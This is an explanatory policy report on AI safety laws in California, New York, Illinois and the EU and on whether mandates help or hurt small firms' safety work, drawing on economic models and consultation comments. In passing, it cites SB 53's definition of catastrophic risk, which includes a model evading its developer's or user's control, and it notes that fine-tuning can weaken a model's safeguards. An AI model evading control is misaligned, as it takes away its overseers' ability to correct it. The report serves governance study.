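# How AI developers respond to government safety mandates, and what the mandates do to small firms' safety work

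## Which safety rules do AI developers face, and how do they treat small firms?

AI safety mandates are government rules that require AI developers to look for risks in their products, reduce them and report on them. The European Union passed the first broad one, the AI Act, in 2024. California followed in September 2025 with a law on the developers of very large models, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The companies these rules might reach range from those with thousands of staff that train their own models to those with thirty people that build a single product on a rented model.

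A company's safety capacity is the staff time, money, expertise and testing access it can put into finding and reducing the risks of its AI. Testing access includes computing power for experiments and help from outside evaluators. In a small firm, one engineer may supply most of this capacity and also have to write the documents a regulator wants. A firm's compliance cost is what it spends on meeting a rule and proving that it has done so. Some of this spending can also count as safety work, since a test required by law may uncover a real fault. Governments and companies disagree about whether mandates build up a small firm's safety work or use up the capacity for it, and the effect depends largely on what the rules require and which firms they cover.

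### Law, codes and guidance

A company can be penalized for breaking a binding law, or mandate, but not for ignoring guidance, such as the advice on managing AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A code of practice falls between the two. Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's 2025 Code of Practice, but the legal duties behind it are binding. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR, explains that a company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show by other adequate means that it complies with the AI Act.

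Nonbinding guidance can shape how companies comply with binding laws. California requires large developers to describe how they work national standards into their safety policies, and National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies to align those policies with a NIST document.

### California's SB 53

Legislators use the number of arithmetic operations needed to train an AI model, which its developer can estimate in advance, as a rough proxy for how capable, and so how dangerous, the model might be. Under California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose "foundation model" with more than 10^26 operations (enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A frontier developer becomes a "large" one if it and its affiliates together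 had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The law deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. The law does not cover unfair hiring decisions, a common worry about everyday AI products.

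Every frontier developer, even one with no revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report need only include the developer's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or silence or punish risk staff who report a serious danger. Nothing in this lower tier requires a developer to test its model for dangerous capabilities.

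Testing enters with the upper tier. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the law's name for a safety framework. The document has to cover ten subjects, among them:

- how the company decides that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability
- what it does to reduce the risk, and how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft
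- how it handles risks from its own internal use of the model

The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Its transparency reports must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The statute requires these summaries only from large frontier developers, although the Future of Privacy Forum's early explainer, *California’s SB 53*, lists them as a requirement for every frontier developer. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, by default every three months, and give risk staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns.

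The fines also depend on the developer's size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for breaking promises in its framework. The law sets no such fine for a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its report, although an employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

The legislature deliberately treats smaller firms more gently. Its findings, as AGORA reproduces them, call for tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also say that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that new legislation may then be necessary. The thresholds may therefore change. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, though only the legislature can adopt a change.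 The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, where it collected public comments until June 2026, lists what the department must weigh, including whether a developer can tell before training starts that the law will cover it.

SB 53 could also add to small firms' capacity. It creates a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

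### New York and Illinois

SB 53 is a narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 53 dropped several of the earlier bill's provisions, including yearly outside audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Both have since appeared in legislation in other states.

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible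 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's two thresholds and most of its duties. It keeps the 72-hour deadline and requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules and consider extra reporting requirements, so developers' duties may grow.

Illinois adopted the same thresholds when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026. Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and developer from holding a financial interest in each other and gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied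 with the law's framework and transparency requirements. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Thresholds | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for "large" | Same | Same |
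| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Large developers |
| State filing and share of regulator's costs | No | Large developers; renewal every two years | Large developers; yearly renewal |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

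Lawyers disagree on whether the state laws amount to one standard or several. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. The disagreement matters mainly to large developers, which will have to file in more than one state.

Most small firms have no obligations under any of the three sets of rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies which only use, host or license other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under RAISE. A firm that fine-tunes another company's very large model is a slightly harder case, because the original training run counts toward the size of the model. But the California and New York definitions refer to computing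 power that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use", so on a natural reading, a small firm does not become a frontier developer by fine-tuning such a model.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates both models and the systems that companies build from them. Its duties depend on what a model can do or what a system is for, and it does not exempt developers for having low revenue.

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can integrate into many products. Article 53 requires the model's maker to keep technical documentation for regulators, give developers who build products with the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic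 risk, which broadly means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The maker must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless that argument succeeds, Article 55 also requires the maker to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later.

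High-risk systems form the other large category. They include AI that companies use to screen job applicants, grade students or decide on credit, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts or medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must:

- manage its risks throughout its life and check the quality of its data
- write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and give users proper instructions
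- design it so that people can oversee it, and make it accurate, robust and secure
- run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and correction
- complete a conformity assessment before sale, then monitor the system and report serious incidents

For a small company this is a far longer list than anything in the American laws.

The Act addresses that problem partly through Articles 62 and 63. Article 62 requires national governments to give small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) priority access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where a firm can develop and test a system with a regulator's advice. Governments must also offer SMEs training and a way to ask questions, and help them take part in writing technical standards. Fees for conformity assessment must take account of a firm's size, and the EU's AI Office, the Commission body that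 oversees general-purpose models, must supply standard templates. Article 63, in its 2024 wording, let microenterprises (under ten staff) meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way, but they still had to meet the Act's other requirements. The Act also provides for a shorter technical documentation form for SMEs and lower maximum fines when they breach the high-risk rules.

These provisions help small firms learn how to comply and make it cheaper to prove that they have. The firms still have the underlying safety duties, whereas American rules leave most small firms out. Sandboxes and training could also improve a firm's ability to do safety work, if governments provide them well.

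In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed the duties for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, and links the delay to standards and support that were not yet ready. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, six days before the high-risk duties were to start. Duties for listed uses such as hiring now begin on 2 December 2027, which Tech Jacks Solutions counts as a 16-month delay. Duties for AI in products that existing safety laws cover begin on 2 August 2028, the date Hyperight's *EU's "Digital Omnibus" Passes* gave when the change was still a proposal.

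The Omnibus widened the reliefs for small firms, mainly by extending them to larger companies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that several simplifications for SMEs now also cover "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown SME status but have fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover or assets. Existing SMEs also benefit. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* lists simplified documentation and streamlined quality management for both groups, whereas the 2024 text had reserved the Article 63 relief for microenterprises.

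Help from national sandboxes will arrive later than planned. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), national authorities now have until 2 August 2027 to open them, although the AI Office may set up its own sandbox with priority for smaller companies. Under the new deadline, a firm making a hiring tool could have as little as four months between the opening of its national sandbox and the start of its duties. In *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), ACT, a trade association that had called the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies, welcomes the changes but still sees gaps.

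### Small in staff, revenue or compute

These laws define "small firm" differently. Unless it says otherwise, this report uses the EU's definition of an SME, which is a company with fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Because a company needs to meet only one of the two financial limits, a start-up with hundreds of millions in the bank and few sales can still qualify. A firm can lose SME status if another company owns a large share of it, because the EU then adds some or all of the owner's staff and finances to the firm's own.

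The American laws classify developers first by compute and then by the previous year's revenue, regardless of headcount. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a tiny subsidiary of a technology giant is "large" as soon as it passes the compute threshold. Investors' money does not count, so a laboratory that has raised $2 billion and sold almost nothing would stay in the lower tier even if it trained one of the largest models in the world. New York's original test, which was based on spending on computing power, would have classified that laboratory as a large developer.

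### Three invented firms

Suppose a company with 30 employees and €4 million in yearly sales sells a tool that ranks job applicants' CVs. The tool runs on a model rented from a large developer, and its customers are in Europe and the United States. The three state laws do not apply to the company, but ordinary employment and discrimination law does. In the EU, it is the provider of a high-risk system and must meet the full list of duties from 2 December 2027. If the tool is on the market before then, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The company can use the shorter documentation form and the lighter quality management rules, and it has priority access to a sandbox. It does not benefit from the reduced assessment fees, because makers of hiring tools carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The maximum fine for breaching its main duties is normally €15 million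 or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for an SME it is the lower of the two, which here is €120,000.

A laboratory of 60 people with sales of €5 million has trained a general-purpose model with 3 x 10^25 operations and offers it in Europe. That is less than a third of the compute that would make it a frontier developer in the United States, but three times the European threshold for systemic risk. The laboratory must therefore meet the documentation duties of Article 53 and, unless the Commission accepts that its model is an exception, the testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security duties of Article 55. Those duties apply now. The laboratory is an SME, like the CV company, but the main reliefs for SMEs concern high-risk systems and do little for it. It does not get the lower ceiling on fines either. Article 101 of the 2024 text allows fines on makers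 of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so this laboratory could be fined up to €15 million, three times its yearly sales.

If the developer used slightly more than 7 x 10^25 additional operations to train the same model further, the total would pass 10^26. California would then require the developer to produce a transparency report and incident reports, but not a framework.

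The last firm has 5,000 staff, $3 billion in revenue and a model trained with 10^27 operations, which it sells everywhere. It must meet both sets of EU duties for general-purpose models and all the requirements of California's SB 53. From 1 January 2027 it must also file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, pay its share of both regulators' costs and report incidents to both states within 72 hours. New York's framework requirement starts on the same day, and the Illinois framework and audit requirements start a year later. If the firm had the same staff and model but only $400 million in revenue, none of the three states would require a framework, an audit or a disclosure statement from it.

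## How could a written requirement help or hurt a small team's safety work?

Of the three invented firms, the company that ranks CVs has the fewest people and the longest list of duties. Suppose two of its 30 employees work on safety. The AI Act could make their work more useful, or it could take up their time with paperwork. The reasons to expect either outcome come mostly from argument and economic models, and each reason holds only under certain conditions.

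### What a requirement can add

A small team can lose weeks deciding what to test. A requirement that lists the risks and explains what counts as an adequate check saves that time. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, lists this clarity among the advantages of placing duties directly on firms that adapt other companies' models. The saving depends on how specific the requirement is and on whether anyone knows how to run the test. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, found its own written capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful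 models were available before they ended. A two-person team with a vague standard would find such a question even harder to settle.

Safety staff can also use a written requirement to argue for money or for delaying a launch. Anthropic calls its voluntary safety policy an "internal forcing function". The policy required certain safeguards before the company could release more capable models, and the company credits it with helping to produce better classifiers, filters that block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the commitment need not be ironclad, because a company will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing its own standard.

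This is a large company's account of a policy it wrote for itself. A mandate would work the same way only if a firm has someone whose job is safety, a manager who would otherwise refuse that person's request, and money to fund it. A 30-person firm may not have the money. Such pressure can also work against safety. Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that burdensome duties above a threshold gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached it.

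Competition is another reason to want a rule, because safety work takes time and a company that skips it can launch sooner. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A mandate removes that advantage if it covers those competitors and the regulator catches the ones that ignore it.

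The argument also assumes that skipping the work is profitable, which is not always true. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several competing firms that build on the same AI model and bear the cost of their own accidents. In the model, competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit. A rule therefore has less to correct where customers notice failures and leave than where the harm falls on outsiders, such as job applicants who never learn why a tool ranked them last.

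Customers may also buy more readily from a firm that can show it has met a standard. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe uncertainty about AI risk as a major barrier to business adoption, and report that some suppliers offer unlimited indemnities to keep sales up. They model a product's value to a buyer as its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, which is the spread of possible outcomes multiplied by the buyer's aversion to risk. Suppose a CV tool is expected to save an employer €100,000, with a spread of €60,000, and the employer's aversion is 0.5. The tool is then worth €70,000 to the employer, and a credible audit that halves the spread raises that to €85,000. An unknown small firm probably has more to gain from this than a famous one. But this only works if buyers trust the audit and unsafe products fail it.

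### What a requirement can take away

Some compliance work, such as reading the law, deciding whether it applies and setting up records, takes similar effort in a firm of any size. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that large firms can afford compliance teams, while smaller ones must pay consultants or build the skills from scratch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds the same pattern in studies of the EU's data protection law, though the overall costs there were modest. Legislators can reduce the burden on small firms by reserving the heaviest duties for large ones, as California did.

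Documentation can also take the place of testing. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that chooses how open its system is to inspection and how much to reduce the harm the system causes. Buyers insist on a minimum level of openness, such as a set of documents. The vendor meets that minimum exactly, then reduces harm only as far as the expected penalties justify, a result the paper calls "proxy compliance". A regulator needs evidence to impose most penalties, and the vendor controls much of that evidence. Customers who would find switching expensive have little reason to look for more evidence.

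In the paper's numerical example, the best level of harm reduction for society is 0.60. A vendor with heavily locked-in customers and no independent auditor chooses 0.23. Making it easier for customers to switch raises the figure to 0.33, and adding a strong independent audit raises it to 0.60. Mandatory incident reporting and liability for actual harm also help, because the vendor cannot weaken them by withholding documents.

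The paperwork has some value even in this model. If customers could never switch, the vendor would still choose a level of about 0.18, only because the required openness makes some failures detectable. The model also treats documentation and harm reduction as separate, so work on one never takes time from the other. In a small team the same engineer does both, which makes the problem worse.

A rule may target a risk that a firm's product hardly poses. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) points out that the concerns about a medical screening chatbot may not apply to a grammar checker built on similar technology. If the CV company had to test whether its product helps with biological weapons, it would learn nothing about whether its rankings disadvantage older applicants. Regulators can avoid this mismatch by setting a goal and letting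 each firm choose its own tests, but the firm then has to spend time choosing them again.

Finally, a firm may avoid the duty by stopping a training run just below a compute threshold or by staying out of a market. Williams and colleagues expect that high compliance costs would lead some small developers to leave or never enter, and others to break the rule because they lack the money to comply or doubt that anyone will check. The effect on safety depends on which firms leave. Customers of a careless firm may end up with a safer product if it leaves, but when a careful firm leaves, the market also loses its safety work. A firm can stay below a threshold only if it controls what the threshold measures. The CV company cannot escape its duties by using less computing power, because those duties depend on what its tool does.

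### A worked budget

A simple calculation shows how some of these effects combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Measure a team's safety capacity in person-months a year. Let F be the compliance work, and f the share of it that improves safety. Then:

change in useful safety work = added budget + search time saved − (1 − f) × F

Two safety staff, for example, have 24 person-months a year. Before a written rule applies, they spend three of those months deciding what to test and 21 on useful work. Under the rule, they no longer need the three months but spend eight on compliance, which leaves 16 for their own plans. The useful total is then 20 months if half of the compliance work improves safety and 22 if three-quarters of it does, compared with 21 before the rule. The team breaks even if 62.5% of the compliance work improves safety.

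| | Small firm, f = 0.5 | Small firm, f = 0.75 | Large firm, f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety budget (person-months) | 24 | 24 | 600 |
| Added budget | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Search time saved | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Compliance work, F | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Change in useful safety work | −1 | +1 | −5 |
| Change as share of budget | about −4% | about +4% | under −1% |

In the example, the large firm has 25 times the small firm's budget but only twice its compliance work, to reflect the fixed costs of compliance. It loses more months than the small firm, but they are a much smaller share of its budget.

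The small firm's result depends heavily on how much time the rule saves it. A team that already knew what to test saves no time, so with f at 0.5 it loses four months, a sixth of its budget. But if the founder pays for one extra person-month because of the rule, that cancels the loss in the first column.

F and f depend on more than the law itself. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that AI systems are becoming too complex and changeable for people to check by hand, and that developers will have little choice but to automate compliance. If software cut the small firm's compliance work from eight months to four, the firm would gain a month even with f at 0.5. Automatically written documents might do less for safety, but f would have to fall to 0.25 to cancel that gain. Enforcement also affects f, because a firm whose regulator sees only documents has reason to do compliance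 work with a low f.

The formula's most important omission is whether the displaced work was better than the required work. With f at 0.5, the team gives up five months of its own projects for four months of useful required work. If the required tests catch twice as many serious faults per month as those projects would have, the product becomes safer. But suppose the team had already found its tool's worst weakness and now has to postpone the repair. If a month of that repair improves safety as much as two months of the required work, the product becomes less safe even with f at 0.75.

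The formula also leaves out rivals, customers, and the supplier of the underlying model, which may change its own safety work when a rule binds the small firm. It treats the first year's costs as typical, though they are probably the highest.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

Laufer and colleagues study that last possibility as a game. The players are a regulator, a developer that makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. They move in this order:

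1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and brings it to some level of safety.
4. The specialist adapts the model and can add more safety.

Either firm can also walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, safety is a single number and revenue rises in proportion to the final level, so buyers pay for safety. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, which means that every further step costs more than the one before. Write s₀ for the level the developer reaches and s₁ for the final level. With the simplest numbers and an equal split of the revenue, the payoffs are:

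developer: ½ × s₁ − s₀²

specialist: ½ × s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²

With no rule, each firm adds 0.25 and the final level is 0.5. Suppose the regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49, slightly less than the firms already achieve together. This changes what happens if the developer does nothing. Without the rule, the specialist would still add only 0.25, so revenue would halve and the developer would lose money. With the rule, the specialist has to reach 0.49 by itself or leave. The developer therefore spends nothing on safety, and the specialist stops at 0.49 because going further would not pay.

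| Rule | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second row keeps the equal split to make the logic easier to follow. In the paper's version of this example, the firms renegotiate once they know the rule, and the developer gets about 88 percent of the revenue. The developer then does nearly as much safety work as before, but the final level is again 0.49 and the specialist earns nothing.

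A floor of 0.49 reduces safety only slightly, from 0.50, but a lower floor can do more damage. With an equal split, the formulas imply that any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety to the level of the floor, so safety can fall by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer prefers to carry on as before. At 0.5 or above, the rule cannot reduce safety, because it requires at least what the firms would have done anyway. Laufer and colleagues prove that every split in which both firms receive a share has some harmful floor, and the harmful range widens as the developer's share grows.

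The third row of the table shows why firms might welcome a stronger rule. Safety doubles, and both firms earn more than they did without regulation. The firms could not get this result with a promise alone. Once the developer had invested enough to reach 0.5, the specialist would do best to add only 0.25 and stop at 0.75, leaving the developer worse off than with no agreement. The developer can foresee this, so it would not invest unless a rule binding both firms made the promise credible.

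The results hold when the firms also choose how well the product performs. Across 49,686 simulated games, the harmful rules were weak and fell mainly on the specialist, while the rules that benefited both firms fell about equally on both.

The backfiring depends on the assumptions that the developer moves first, knows the specialist will obey the rule, and takes an agreed share of the revenue. The specialist must also be able to replace the developer's safety work with its own, which would often be difficult for a firm that rents a model and cannot see inside it.

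Tsoy changes some of these assumptions, and the backfiring disappears. In that model, several firms compete, the supplier invests before negotiating its fees, and the cost of safety work rises in proportion to the amount. Tsoy attributes the earlier result to that model's quadratic costs and its failure to model competition and bargaining directly.

Different assumptions about costs explain much of the disagreement. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated specialist adds a set amount of safety to whatever it receives, so the developer suffers if it cuts back. A floor removes that deterrent. In Tsoy's model, each firm aims for a target level of safety and already makes up any shortfall, so a floor below the target changes nothing. A floor above the target makes the firms do more, and the supplier never does less than before. A small firm that can buy additional test data at a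 steady price resembles the firms in Tsoy's model. One that relies on a single overworked expert is closer to the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' game, because each further test costs more than the last.

Neither model describes the CV company well. The company probably pays a list price for its AI model instead of negotiating a share of revenue, and its supplier may have thousands of other customers, most of them outside the rules on hiring tools. Such a supplier has little reason to weaken its AI model just because one group of customers must meet a standard. Tsoy assumes that the competing firms are identical, so the analysis cannot show how a small firm fares against a large one. It also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement. In Tsoy's model, very strict rules could lead firms to stop using AI or drive the supplier out of the market.

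The backfiring result is mainly a warning against safety requirements that bind only specialists and are set slightly below the level the market already delivers. The EU binds both specialists and general-purpose developers, although it sets no required level of safety for most general-purpose models. The three state laws do not cover most specialists.

### Should downstream developers carry duties?

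Williams and colleagues define a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another organization's foundation model. The definition includes a firm that builds software around a model to turn it into an agent, but excludes one that uses the model without modifying it.

The case for regulating these firms is that they can undo the original developer's safety work. Fine-tuning often costs less than 1 percent of the original training, and research cited in the paper found that even harmless training data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Modifications can also make a model much more capable. If only the original developer has duties, a regulator may have no power to act against a dangerous modification. Even light duties, such as registration, would show regulators who these firms are and what risks they pose. But the paper concedes that verifiable cases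 of concrete harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce".

But downstream developers are numerous and varied, and include individuals and start-ups. A regulator could not watch them all, and the costs would fall hardest on the smallest. Many also lack the access they would need to comply. A firm that reaches a model only through its supplier's interface may be unable to tell that it has damaged a safeguard, let alone repair it. Experts are also scarce. If thousands of firms had to produce safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for its use, there might not be enough qualified people to write them well or enough officials to review them properly.

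Governments could put the duty on the original developer instead. The developer could test how easily others can remove its model's safeguards, monitor fine-tuning, restrict risky changes and share information with its customers. Good documentation from the developer reduces compliance work for small firms that use its model. But the developer cannot foresee every modification, and has little control once it has published a model's weights. It might also protect itself by banning modifications that small firms need.

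Voluntary guidance and ordinary liability law cost small firms less than a written requirement does. But firms with few resources may ignore guidance, and an injured person may struggle to prove that a developer was careless.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance, adding duties for original developers, and monitoring whether modified models cause harm before going further. If downstream duties prove necessary, they would apply only to firms that modify an already regulated model and either knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards or have another reason to believe the modification could create an unacceptable risk. One such reason might be heavy use of computing power, perhaps a tenth of the threshold that applies to original developers. These firms would register, then show either that their changes had not raised the risk too far or that they had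 dealt with the risk.

This would spare most small firms, including the CV company if it only fine-tuned its rented model on job applications. It would also fail to cover a firm that weakened a safeguard without realizing it, unless the supplier had warned that such a change was dangerous.

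## What do large and small developers say in official consultations?

Developers make many of these arguments themselves when a government invites written comments on a draft. Companies of any size may reply, and American agencies post most of the replies online. The replies show in detail what large technology companies want from safety rules, but they show much less about small firms, partly because analysts have not counted small firms separately.

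### A draft on the misuse of powerful models

In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, published a draft of NIST AI 800-1. The draft gave voluntary guidance on how to stop people from deliberately using powerful models to cause serious harm, for example by designing a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. It covered "dual-use foundation models", which a 2023 executive order by President Biden defined as models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and many possible uses. Such models must also perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or be easy to modify to perform well at them.

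The draft's seven objectives applied mainly to the developer that first trained the model. That developer would anticipate how people might misuse the model, decide what level of risk was unacceptable, and release the model only if the risk stayed below that level. After release, it would look for and respond to misuse, publish regular transparency reports, and send details of incidents to AI incident databases. This account of the practices comes from *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a comment by Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) that has the same title as NIST's draft.

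The guidance could have applied well beyond the largest laboratories. Schuett and colleagues estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the definition's tests for size and training method. They thought few, if any, posed serious risks, but they worried that the vague wording about dangerous tasks would make some companies too cautious. A small firm with a model of that size would have had to work out whether the guidance applied to it.

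### What the commenters objected to

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, made the most direct complaint about firm size. It told NIST that the practices placed "a disproportionate burden" on every developer outside a handful of very large AI companies. It argued that multinational corporations could carry out some of the practices more easily than academic laboratories, community projects or early-stage start-ups. Mozilla therefore asked for methods that scale with a developer's resources, and for tiers "based on project size or impact".

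A three-person project can release a model that millions of people download, which would put it in a low tier if tiers were based on size but a high one if they were based on impact. Mozilla conceded that tiers might add some risk but argued that they would manage risk better in the long run, because guidance that suits only large companies would alienate everyone else. This is the fixed-cost argument again, and Mozilla did not estimate how many hours or how much money any practice would take.

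Much of Mozilla's comment was about open models, whose weights the developer publishes, rather than company size. The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, pointed to recommendations that developers be able to withdraw access to a model, monitor its use and moderate its behavior after release. The developer of an open model cannot do these things for copies that other people run. Large companies such as Meta face this difficulty as much as start-ups do, so relief for open models is a poor substitute for relief for small firms.

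The AI Alliance raised small companies mainly when it discussed conflicting rules, which it said create compliance costs that those companies cannot afford. It also objected that NIST had listed seven unsolved problems in managing misuse risk, then recommended practices that assumed they were solved. For instance, NIST asked developers to measure threats without explaining how to choose or rank them. This objection may matter more to small teams than the one about conflicting rules, although the group did not present it that way, because a firm with two safety staff probably cannot pay researchers to invent a missing method as a large laboratory can.

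In *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body with nearly 400 member companies, similarly urged NIST to match its recommendations to what is technically feasible and to label a practice "aspirational" where no technical guidance exists. SIIA did not mention firm size, but it warned that legislators copy NIST's voluntary guidance into law, and gave Colorado's AI law as an example. If that happened with AI 800-1, a practice that a small firm could safely ignore might become a legal duty.

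Schuett and colleagues at GovAI, who do not build models for sale, made the most detailed proposal for treating developers differently. They wanted the guidance to consider the risks and benefits of a developer's models and the developer's ability to carry out costly practices. Under their proposal, developers of models trained with less than 10^26 operations would not need to prepare a safety case and could write fewer and shorter threat profiles, which describe who might misuse a model and how.

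The researchers also asked NIST to say which practices most developers should prioritize. This could help a small team more than an exemption would. A team with time for only four of twenty practices could use a ranked list to choose them, but an exemption would let it do less without any guidance on which practices to keep.

Along with lighter rules, they wanted developers of the most capable models to do more, including adopting safety frameworks and giving some information directly to the government. They also suggested applying parts of the guidance to biological design tools, which may not count as foundation models. That would have given small laboratories that make such tools more to do.

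### What NIST changed

NIST released a second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credits comments from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society. The table compares the second draft with some of the requests.

| Request | Who made it | January 2025 draft |
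|---|---|---|
| Tiers by project size or impact | Mozilla | Not among NIST's listed changes; the scope section allows for differences in size and resources |
| Lighter practices below 10^26 operations | Schuett and colleagues | The definition still has no compute threshold |
| Priorities among the practices | Schuett and colleagues | Developers should consider all seven objectives together |
| Judging a model by the risk it adds to existing tools | AI Alliance, SIIA | Adopted |
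| Guidance for companies other than the first developer | AI Alliance, SIIA | New advice for eight groups, from cloud providers to the public |
| Better treatment of open models | Mozilla, AI Alliance, SIIA | Changes to support "proportional application" |

The commenters may not have caused all of these changes. For example, another US agency had already recommended judging open models by the risk they add, so NIST might have adopted that approach anyway.

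The scope section notes that implementation "may vary depending on the size and resources of the developer". This allows small developers to do less but doesn't specify what they can safely leave out. NIST's summary of the main changes has an entry for open models but none for small developers.

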